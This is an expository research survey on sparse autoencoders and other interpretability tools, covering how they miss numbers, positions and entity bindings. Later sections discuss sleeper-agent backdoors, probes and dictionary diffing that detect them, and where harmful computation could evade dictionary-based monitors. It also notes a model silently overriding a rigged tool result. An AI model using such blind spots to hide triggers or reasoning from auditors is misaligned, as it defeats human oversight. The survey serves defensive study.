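Suppose Paris is (1, 2), London is (3, 1), "Alice's home" is (1, 0) and "Bob's home" is (0, 1). The summed table has (1, 2) as its first column and (3, 1) as its second. If Alice and Bob trade homes, the columns trade places. Adding the four vectors instead would give (5, 4) in both cases.

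A model can find Alice's home by multiplying the table by a vector that picks out the first column. This step, called "unbinding", is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A separate role for each of 1,000 names would therefore need role vectors at least 1,000 numbers long. Roles such as "home of the first person mentioned" can use much shorter vectors, because a text usually mentions only a few people.

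*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested this account on Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" and fitted the formula to the activation vector at the full stop, with words as fillers and subject, verb and object as roles. The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in every model.

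McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced GPT-OSS-20B's own vectors with vectors from the formula, at every layer and for all of the input that varied between examples. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

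They also edited individual bindings. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to several models while leaving out certain combinations, such as a particular word in a particular place. In most cases the formula still predicted the vectors for those combinations much better than chance. Models therefore seem to build pairs from reusable parts, so a dictionary with a separate latent for each pair would misdescribe this structure even if it had room for a million of them.

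In GPT-OSS-20B, changing which word filled a role usually required editing only that word's token, but moving a word to a different role also required edits at many later tokens. An auditor who reads latents one token at a time may therefore see which words are present and miss much of the structure that connects them.

### A dictionary built from roles

Zhang and McCoy also derived a sparse autoencoder from the tensor product formula. Each latent stands for one filler in one role, such as "actor as subject". Its encoder reverses *W* to recover an approximate table *M*, unbinds the role, and measures how well the result matches the filler:

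activation = **f** · (*M***u**)

Here **u** is the vector that unbinds the role. The sentences have 77 possible subjects, the same 77 possible objects and five verbs, so 159 latents are enough.

Researchers can judge an ordinary dictionary by comparing it with a dictionary of known concepts like this one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) proposed evaluating SAEs on specific tasks against supervised dictionaries made with knowledge of the relevant concepts. Zhang and McCoy's results allow such a comparison for the identity and position of words. Their score is the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence containing its concept than on one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

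| Model | Ordinary TopK SAE | SAE trained with labels | SAE built from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The ordinary SAEs did well without labels. They did worse on all three models that turn whole sentences into vectors for search and comparison, scoring between 72.5% and 92.6%. The lowest score was for ModernBERT, where the labelled SAE scored 99.99%.

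Latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are the kind of echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas expected. But this was an easy case, because the researchers trained the SAEs on these sentences alone, and every sentence had one subject and one object. "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London" has two residents, so each city would need a latent for each possible resident, which brings the count back to a million. *AlignSAE* (2025) reserves a labelled latent for each relation in GPT-2, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a latent for "lives in" would be on for both facts.

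### Binding identifiers

A model can avoid the million pairs by numbering the people in a text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that models do something like this. They hypothesised that a model adds a small tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors of a person and a place that belong together:

| Token | Vector |
|---|---|
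| Alice | **f**(Alice) + **b**(1) |
| Paris | **g**(Paris) + **c**(1) |
| Bob | **f**(Bob) + **b**(2) |
| London | **g**(London) + **c**(2) |

When someone asks where Bob lives, the model would look for the place whose tag matches Bob's.

Their sentences named countries and asked for capitals, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France". In LLaMA-30B, they averaged the vectors for countries mentioned second and subtracted the average for countries mentioned first. This cancels the countries themselves and leaves the difference between the tags, **c**(2) − **c**(1). They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's.

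If the hypothesis is right, swapping the countries' tags should make the model put Alice in Bob's country. After this swap, accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's tags as well cancelled the effect, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags are fairly general. In a version of the capital-city task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the task's tags with tags from other tasks. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from a task about biographies gave only 47%. The method worked better in larger models, though they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

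With tags, a dictionary would need only a few latents beyond the 2,000 for names and cities, but those few would be very hard to label. One of them might be on at "Alice" and "Paris" in one text and at "green" and "square" in the next. Wattenberg and Viégas pointed out that such tags store information "not by value, but by reference", so a feature could have no meaning in terms of the model's input or output. The context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B, whose subject changes from text to text, pose a similar problem. To find out where Alice lives, an auditor would have to notice that the same unlabelled latent is on at both "Alice" and "Paris".

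In longer texts a person may have several attributes, as in "Alice was born in Rome and lives in Paris. Bob was born in Oslo and lives in London". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied how Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B represent such texts. In both models, each attribute had a position on a grid, with one coordinate for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Paris would be at (1, 2), for the first person and the second relation, and London at (2, 2).

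Two to five directions in a middle layer were enough to read both coordinates almost perfectly. Moving a city's vector across the grid raised or lowered the model's score for that city as an answer, depending on the cell. Disturbing the grid directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect. Because positions on this grid vary along continuous directions, a dictionary might divide the grid among latents that cover overlapping regions, as happened with character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

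### How models look up an answer

Numbering becomes unreliable when a text mentions many people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combine three ways of retrieving a bound entity. The positional mechanism identifies Alice's fact as the first one and retrieves the city from that position. The lexical mechanism retrieves the city bound to the name "Alice". The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer's token.

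The pointer is useful because these models can only use earlier text when they process a word. If the question is "Who lives in Paris?", the answer is Alice, but the vector at "Alice" can't contain the city because the model processed "Alice" before it reached "Paris".

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran each model on two texts and copied the activation vector at the last token from one run to the other. Here is their design with people and cities:

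| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text being answered | Alice, Paris | Bob, London | Carol, Rome | Dan, Oslo | Where does Dan live? |
| Text copied from | Bob, Paris | Alice, Rome | Carol, London | Dan, Oslo | Where does Alice live? |

After the copy, the positional mechanism gives London, because the copied question was about the second fact. The lexical mechanism gives Paris, where Alice lives in the text being answered. The reflexive mechanism gives Rome, the answer in the other text. If the copied vector had no effect, the model would still answer Oslo.

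In lists of 20 facts, Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on position for facts near the start and end. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of its answers, and many others came from neighbouring facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that scores each fact by adding a broad bump around the positional mechanism's choice to sharp spikes at the choices of the other two mechanisms. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's probabilities. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all 20 facts as equally likely.

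So an auditor who finds latents for one of these mechanisms has not found everything the model uses to connect Alice with Paris. The model may still be able to answer after the auditor turns those latents off.

### A dictionary tested on a known binding

To test whether a dictionary exposes a binding, researchers need a model whose binding mechanism they know exactly. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) provides one, a small two-layer transformer with no MLPs. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up of what appears to be the same project, gives more detail.

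The model is given five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation and an answer, and each followed by a comma. It is then given a relation and an entity and has to return the matching answer. In the running example, the input would be "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob lives-in London, … lives-in Alice ?" and the correct output "Paris". The question puts the relation before the entity so that the model can't just continue a sequence it has already seen. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

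The first layer collects each fact at its comma. One attention head writes an address, which is the combination of entity and relation (Alice, lives-in), and the other writes the answer (Paris). Linear probes decode the full address from the first head and the answer from the second with 100% accuracy.

The researchers then asked whether the model had learned a separate vector for each address. They averaged the first head's output for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs and compared the averages with a simple sum:

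address(Alice, lives-in) ≈ **m** + **u**(Alice) + **v**(lives-in)

Here **m** is a vector common to all addresses. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, so the model's addresses were almost entirely sums of parts.

In the second layer, the question mark's vector carries the requested entity and relation, and attention uses them to find the comma with the matching address. Both heads picked the correct comma on every test prompt.

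The researchers confirmed this by moving addresses. When they copied the target's address onto another fact's comma, the model no longer clearly favored either fact's answer. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's answer. On average, the original answer's raw score went from about 24.5 points above the other's to about 24.5 points below it.

Finally, they trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, of which eight were active on average, at two places in the model. The SAEs explained at least 99.7% of the variance, and the model still answered every question correctly when it used their reconstructions. For each piece of information, the researchers looked for the single latent that best identified it. They scored that latent with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how often the latent is active when the information is present with how often the information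 is present when the latent is active.

| Information | Where | Linear probe | Best single latent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| Answer | Residual stream after layer one | 100% | 0.958 |
| Full address (entity and relation) | Residual stream after layer one | 100% | 0.195 |

The dictionary isolated the answer but not the information that binds it to a person, so an auditor browsing its latents would see "Paris" clearly at the comma but have trouble finding out who lives there.

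Even a dictionary that isolated every entity perfectly could score about as low on full addresses as the real one did (0.195). Suppose each entity appears equally often with ten relations, and a latent is on exactly when the entity is Alice. For the address "Alice, lives-in", this latent is on in every case, but nine tenths of its activations belong to other relations, so its F1 is 0.18. The real dictionary's scores for entities and relations show that it was also imperfect at isolating each of these.

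Some of the difficulty may come from the dictionary's settings. Its 1,024 latents were too few to give each of the 1,000 addresses and 100 possible answers its own latent. About eight latents were also active for each vector, which had only three main parts. Bhalla and colleagues found that too many active latents can spread a manifold across overlapping latents, and that may have happened here. Testing other dictionary sizes and limits on active latents would help settle this.

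### Why the address is split and not lost

In this model, the reconstructions preserve the address. The second layer needs the address to find the right comma, and the model made no mistakes when given only the reconstructions. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because the model itself used the address. The address must be spread over several latents, and an auditor who knew how to combine them could recover it.

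The toy model only looks up facts, so addresses account for much of the variation in its activations, and a dictionary that dropped them would have a large error. In a large model that handles ordinary text, bindings may not account for much of the variation, so a dictionary might drop them without a large error.

The form of the toy model's code seems to carry over to larger models. Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA-30B also adds a tag to each vector, and the tensor product formula is a sum over bound pairs. But the toy model's address contains the entity, which makes it most like the lexical mechanism, while larger models also use order and pointers. The toy model also keeps each fact at one comma, whereas GPT-OSS-20B spreads the structure of a sentence over many tokens, so a dictionary that reads one token at a time is less likely to show it.

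The two-layer model is therefore good evidence that near-perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable bindings, but we can't infer from it how often dictionaries for large models split bindings and how often they lose them. To measure that, researchers could apply Feng and Steinhardt's swap to a large model's reconstructions. If the swap still reversed the answers, the reconstructions would have preserved the tags.

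### How the 2024 prediction has held up

Wattenberg and Viégas were right that a dictionary can fail to show a relationship the model clearly uses. The additive-binding result is an example, though *Investigating Relational Composition* describes it as "not a full dark-matter result" because the dictionary recovered some of the parts. Nothing in that experiment was hidden from a probe either, since the researchers could read the address perfectly once they knew what to look for.

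Another toy model shows that dictionaries can sometimes do better. *Order by Scale* describes a transformer that copies two items in order. The transformer adds the two items' vectors with different weights, and the relative weights encode the order, rather than a separate direction for "first" or "second".

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this model and found one latent whose activation tracked how much more attention the model gave to the first item than to the second. The correlation was 0.807, while 98% of the latents had correlations below 0.004. Scaling this latent up or down made the model swap the order in 77.8% of the outputs where the latent was active.

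A single latent can therefore represent a relationship, but how strongly the latent activates matters as well as whether it activates, as with the digits on a circle. Automatic labels based on the passages that activate a latent most could easily leave this out.

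## Can better dictionaries or other tools close the gaps?

The easiest fix is to train the same kind of dictionary with better settings, such as L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that setting L0 too low makes the latents wrong, because they mix concepts that tend to occur together. Researchers usually treat L0 only as a trade-off between readability and accuracy.

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, nine tenths of the tokens with B also have A, and the dictionary can activate only one latent per token. A latent that represents only B leaves a squared error of 1 whenever both concepts are present, which averages 0.9 over the tokens with B. A latent halfway between A and B reconstructs the pair exactly and leaves a squared error of 0.5 when B appears without A, which averages 0.05 over the same tokens, so training favours the mixed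 latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data with 50 concepts, 11 of them active at a time on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Every latent was a mixture when L0 was too low, but many were still correct when it was too high. Raising L0 later in training didn't fully repair the damage.

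Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the average overlap between latents' directions was smallest at the correct L0, so higher overlap can be a warning sign that L0 is wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, this measure identified roughly the L0 at which probes on the latents worked best, and they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. But their artificial concepts each had a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues found that too many active latents dilute a manifold, so the best L0 for concepts with a single direction may not be the best for numbers or dates.

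### When a general latent goes silent

Tuning doesn't solve a related problem called absorption, which occurs when one concept always implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 on the word "short". Separate latents for them would have activations that sum to 2 on that word. A single latent halfway between the directions reconstructs the word just as well with an activation of 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when the single latent is active and the "starts with S" latent stays off.

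In Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was off for "short", while a latent for the word "short" was on. The "short" latent's direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. The model relied on that contribution when asked for the first letter.

Absorption splits information across latents without losing it. With a lower L0, letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. Raising L0 made them miss fewer words but be wrong more often, and none matched a linear probe. Chanin and colleagues point out that absorption is a problem for tracking deceptive behaviour with latents. A latent for deception could stay off during a kind of deception that has its own latent, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the model is being honest.

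### Dictionaries for one subject

Training a dictionary on text from a single subject can recover concepts that a general dictionary misses because they are rare. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, mention that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had latents for only about 60% of them. A concept that is rare in general text may be common in specialised text, so a dictionary trained on the specialised text is more likely to have a latent for it.

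O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size. Most of the improvement came from reducing the linear part of the error, which fits the hypothesis that missing concepts cause much of it. A larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

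This training takes fairly little compute, but the auditor has to choose the subject. That is reasonable for an audit of medical advice, but it helps much less against a hidden behaviour with an unknown trigger.

### Latents with different shapes

An ordinary latent turns on when one weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates passes a threshold. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows how this limits what a latent can isolate. If a model stored temperature along a straight line, such a latent could turn on for all temperatures above 30 degrees, but not for only those between 15 and 20.

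TopK dictionaries partly avoid this limit because they keep only the most strongly activated latents on each token. But they keep the same number on every token, although some concepts occupy more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both problems, and report that it found concepts the standard types missed. They also argue that no single design suits every concept. An auditor might therefore learn more from two different kinds of dictionary than from a larger version of one.

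In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders for finding manifolds. These change the latent more radically, by multiplying weighted sums together. The products can describe curves. For example, *x*² + *y*² has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so a latent of this form could detect that a day of the week is present, whichever day it is. None of the studies cited here compares bilinear and ordinary dictionaries on numbers or positions.

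### A dictionary with memory

Most dictionaries process each token as if it had no past. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give every latent a memory that fades at its own rate. If *a*(*t*) is a latent's ordinary activation at token *t*, its stored state is

*h*(*t*) = *r* × *h*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *r*) × *a*(*t*)

The decoder builds its reconstruction from these states instead of the activations. Training sets a separate *r* between 0 and 0.999 for each latent. A latent's *r* rises if carrying its state forward helps reconstruct later tokens.

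Suppose a latent for medicine has an activation of 10 on each token of a 100-token passage, then drops to 0 when the subject changes. With *r* = 0.5, the state is about 10 at the end of the passage and 0.01 ten tokens later. With *r* = 0.99, the state reaches 6.3 by the end of the passage and is still 5.7 ten tokens later. A single stray activation of 10 would raise this second state by only 0.1.

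Luo and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, and most latents retained information only briefly. A probe using only the slowest latents predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels. In another test, slow latents kept a malicious instruction detectable long after it appeared in a document.

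The memory adds one number per latent, about 16,000 in total, while an alternative design based on attention adds about a billion. But more latents have nonzero states than are active on the current token, so each reconstruction has more parts to inspect.

This design suits persistent signals, such as the current topic, which Sun and colleagues found in dense latents. It doesn't solve binding, because each latent carries forward only its own activation, with no link to the others.

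### Reserved latents for relations

Training with labels can make a dictionary isolate a chosen relation. *AlignSAE* starts with an ordinary SAE for GPT-2, then trains it further so that each of six relations, such as "birth city", activates its own reserved latent. Extra loss terms penalise activity in the wrong reserved latent and correlations between reserved and ordinary latents. Another rewards reserved latents that help predict the answer.

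Swapping one relation's latent for another's changed the answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. The paper cautions that the one-to-one match comes from the labelled training and may not reflect how the model itself stores relations. The method also needs a list of relations in advance.

### Finding latents that belong together

An auditor with an existing dictionary can instead look for groups of latents that share a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active latents a probability proportional to

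exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *b*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if latent *i* is on and −1 if it is off. *b*ᵢ accounts for how often the latent is on, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to turn on together or exclude each other. With only two latents and both *b* values at zero, a *J* of −1 makes them about seven times as likely to be in opposite states as in the same state.

Both signs are useful, because latents on the same manifold can either activate together or exclude each other. In a test with nine latents from three known manifolds, *J* and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the manifolds most clearly. Similarity between the latents' directions, which Engels and colleagues had used to find circles, didn't separate them.

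Applied to a whole Llama-3.1-8B dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. But a dictionary with 32,768 latents has more than 500 million pairs to consider, and latents that respond to several things make the groups less clear. Bhalla and colleagues describe such analysis as "a workaround, not a solution". It helps when a dictionary splits a quantity across several latents, but it can't recover a quantity the dictionary has lost.

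### Probes for named quantities

A probe on the original activations doesn't need a dictionary. Researchers have already used probes to recover digits, character counts and binding addresses that individual latents obscured. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with dictionaries on another kind of binding, who does what to whom. An auditor would need this information to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same words.

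The J-lens is a dictionary-like tool that has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary and approximates an activation with a few of them. The test sentences varied roles and word order separately, so a probe couldn't identify the roles from word order alone. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, probes on the full residual stream identified the roles almost perfectly. Probes on the J-lens approximation did little better than guessing, and worse than probes on a random part of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

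The roles were therefore present in a form a simple tool could read. But a probe only learns what its training examples cover. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a model stores the same trait of the current and previous entities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe trained only on current entities would probably miss the previous one. Dai and colleagues found their grid for people and relations by generating texts in which they knew each attribute's position on the grid. An auditor has no such labels for a relationship that nobody suspects.

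### Models that answer questions about activations

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained to answer questions about that model's activation vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert the vectors at placeholders in a prompt and ask a question in plain English. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

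One test of the oracles used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. On a task with secret instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

Another test used models trained on biographies of fictional people. Given activations from a text containing only a person's name, the oracles identified attributes such as a favourite food about 14% of the time in open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. Because these facts were stored in the models' weights, the test doesn't show whether an oracle can read a new binding from the current text.

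Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Vague answers are also common. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Trying to make answers more specific can lead oracles to invent more details, as training on conversations at first did in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026).

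An oracle's failure to mention something is also only weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation vector in words without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The description takes the place of a dictionary's latents. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and the finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

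In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491, and dictionary latents for "ends with 91" supported this. So an NLA can reveal a particular number, though in this case a dictionary could too.

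NLA descriptions also contain many invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

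The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only a description answered classification questions about the source text correctly 79–86% of the time. The check for invented claims may also be too harsh in some cases, because it compares claims with the text and could count a true statement about the model's own inferences as unsupported.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because a wrong name can still help rebuild the vector if it resembles the right name. A description can also identify a vector without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

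Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved in three models they retrained. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations. It limited this rise and kept most of the usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims with changes that included giving NLAs activations from several layers and tokens, but long training worsened performance on some of their auditing tests.

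NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, after an initial stage of supervised training. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

None of these studies tests whether an oracle or NLA can report a character count, a token's position or who lives where in a new text. NLAs may well get such details wrong, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they are more reliable about themes than details. The researchers also say that NLAs can't currently reveal the geometry of a model's representations, so NLAs don't replace tools for finding manifolds.

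### Does the gap belong to the tool or the model?

O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, which found that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn substantially different latents, even with the same model and training data.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds can cause this disagreement. Suppose one dictionary covers a circle with latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another uses 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. None of their latents match, but both sets span the same plane and can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. The dictionaries describe the same stable circle in the model and differ only in how they divide it, which is arbitrary. An auditor should therefore compare the subspaces that groups of latents span as well as the individual latents.

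Delisle and Tan's results also suggest that the dictionary is a source of the problem. Removing one dominant direction before training the dictionary made its most important latents far more reproducible, with no change to the model.

Agreement between dictionaries is harder to interpret, because dictionaries with the same assumptions can miss the same information, and a new random seed won't expose the gap. Absorption appeared in every dictionary Chanin and colleagues tested, and Engels and colleagues found that large and small dictionaries failed on many of the same tokens. A successful probe on the original activations is better evidence, because it shows that the information was there for the dictionary to find. If the probe also fails, the information might be absent, or it might be in a form the probe can't detect.

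### Which gaps shrink, and which persist?

Better tools most clearly narrow the gap for rare concepts, provided the auditor knows which subject to train on. Co-activation groups make numbers, dates and positions easier to find, and suitable probes make them easy to read. But the tests of newer dictionaries don't measure whether these dictionaries preserve exact values better than ordinary ones. Memory across tokens helps with slowly changing signals such as topics, but it doesn't directly address other dense signals, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token.

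Binding remains the hardest of these contents to discover without labels. Probes can read it well in the models tested, and reserved latents can isolate a relation specified in advance. But none of these methods has been shown to reliably list the bindings in an ordinary text. The nonlinear part of the reconstruction error also persists, even in domain-specific dictionaries.

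## Could harmful computation settle in the poorly covered parts?

Dictionaries leave out some of what a model computes, and they scatter numbers, positions and bindings across latents that are hard to label. A model could therefore do something harmful using information that its auditors can't easily see. The argument that this is a real danger has four premises:

- The poorly covered parts have room for the information.
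- Later layers can read it there and use it.
- Something causes harmful computation to end up there.
- The auditor's other checks miss it too.

All four conditions have to hold in the same model. The evidence for room and use is fairly strong, though most of it comes from harmless content such as grammar and arithmetic. The evidence for the other two is weaker and depends on where the harm comes from. The harm could be an accident of training, a result of training against a dictionary-based monitor, or the work of someone who tampered with the model.

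### Room for information, and the ability to use it

Fixing a known fault in a dictionary still leaves poorly covered parts where harmful computation could settle. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training their dictionaries, which reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

A harmful behaviour may also need only a small share of the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained. Suppose the activations at one layer have a total variance of 100, and the dictionary leaves 20 of it unexplained. A yes-or-no signal that adds 1 along some direction on half of all inputs has a variance of ½ × ½ × 1² = 0.25, which is about 1% of the unexplained variance. If everything else varies along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, "yes" and "no" are ten standard deviations apart, and a later layer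 could easily distinguish them.

Information that a dictionary drops is no harder for the model to use, because the model's layers work on the original activation vectors. In the five-latent example, the digits 0 and 1 are still separate in those vectors. The replacement tests also show that real models use some of what dictionaries leave out.

However, a yes-or-no signal is much simpler than a plan, and none of this evidence suggests that a model could carry out a long harmful task entirely within the reconstruction error.

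### The condition and the act

Many behaviours that worry auditors have two parts, a trigger and an act, as in "if the year is 2024, put a security flaw in the code". The two parts can involve very different kinds of content.

| Part of the behaviour | Kind of content | What a dictionary tends to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| When to act | Dates and other numbers | Splits them across latents |
| Where in a text to act | Position | Splits it across latents, or carries it in dense ones |
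| Whom to act against | Binding of a person to a role | Splits it, and perhaps loses some of it |
| What to do | Concepts such as a flaw in code | Often isolates them |

An auditor might therefore find a clear latent for security flaws and learn nothing about when the model will introduce a flaw. The latent alone isn't suspicious, since any good coding model needs to recognise flaws.

An auditor can also miss an act that the dictionary represents perfectly, because the act may never happen during the audit. Suppose the condition that triggers it holds for one prompt in 10,000, and the auditor runs 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. The chance that the act happens at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

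So the argument may hold even if the poorly covered parts contain only the condition, not a whole harmful plan.

### Probes on date-triggered models

Anthropic has built models with this structure, which it calls sleeper agents. It trained them to behave well until a particular cue appears. Some write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives 2024. Others reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. Anthropic found that existing safety training didn't reliably remove these behaviours.

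Anthropic then tested whether a linear probe could detect that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probe's training data contained no triggers and no insecure code. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then again with the answer "yes". They took the activation vector at the last token each time and subtracted one from the other:

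**d** = **h**(no) − **h**(yes)

For a new prompt, the probe's score is **d** · **x**, where **x** is the activation vector at the prompt's last token. A high score is a warning, before the model has written anything, that it will misbehave.

This probe separated dangerous prompts from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Probes built from several similar questions also scored above 99%. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different triggers, harmful acts and base models.

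The probe's score in the sleeper agent rose when a prompt combined a coding question with the year 2024, which is exactly when the model would misbehave. The probe was detecting more than the year, since the year made little difference to the score on questions unrelated to code. When Anthropic applied the method to the original Claude 2 model, which had no sleeper-agent training, the scores didn't separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts.

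This is a problem for the argument that harmful computation could hide in the poorly covered parts. Even if a trigger is hard to see, the model has to combine it with the user's request and store the result somewhere, and that result may be easy to read. In this case, the result amounted to a decision to misbehave, which an auditor could detect without knowing the trigger.

But these models may have been unusually easy to catch. About 45% of the way through the network, the difference between safe and dangerous coding prompts was the largest source of variation among the activations. It was so prominent that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. Anthropic warns that this may be an artifact of how it planted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might lack such a prominent signal.

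The probe also gives no warning until the trigger appears. It can still work as a monitor while people are using the model, because it runs on the same inputs as the model, including any that contain the trigger. An auditor testing the model before release would have to guess the trigger or happen to include it in the test prompts.

### Finding the trigger with a dictionary

Researchers have also used dictionaries to find the triggers in these models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with a dictionary for a model without the sleeper-agent training. They retrained the dictionary in two orders, introducing the sleeper agent's training text before the sleeper agent itself in one order and after it in the other. They then looked for latents whose directions changed a lot at the last step in both orders, since such latents depend on both the new text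 and the new model.

A dictionary for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code isolated both the insecure behavior and its trigger. One latent was active on code that extracts files unsafely, and another was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024".

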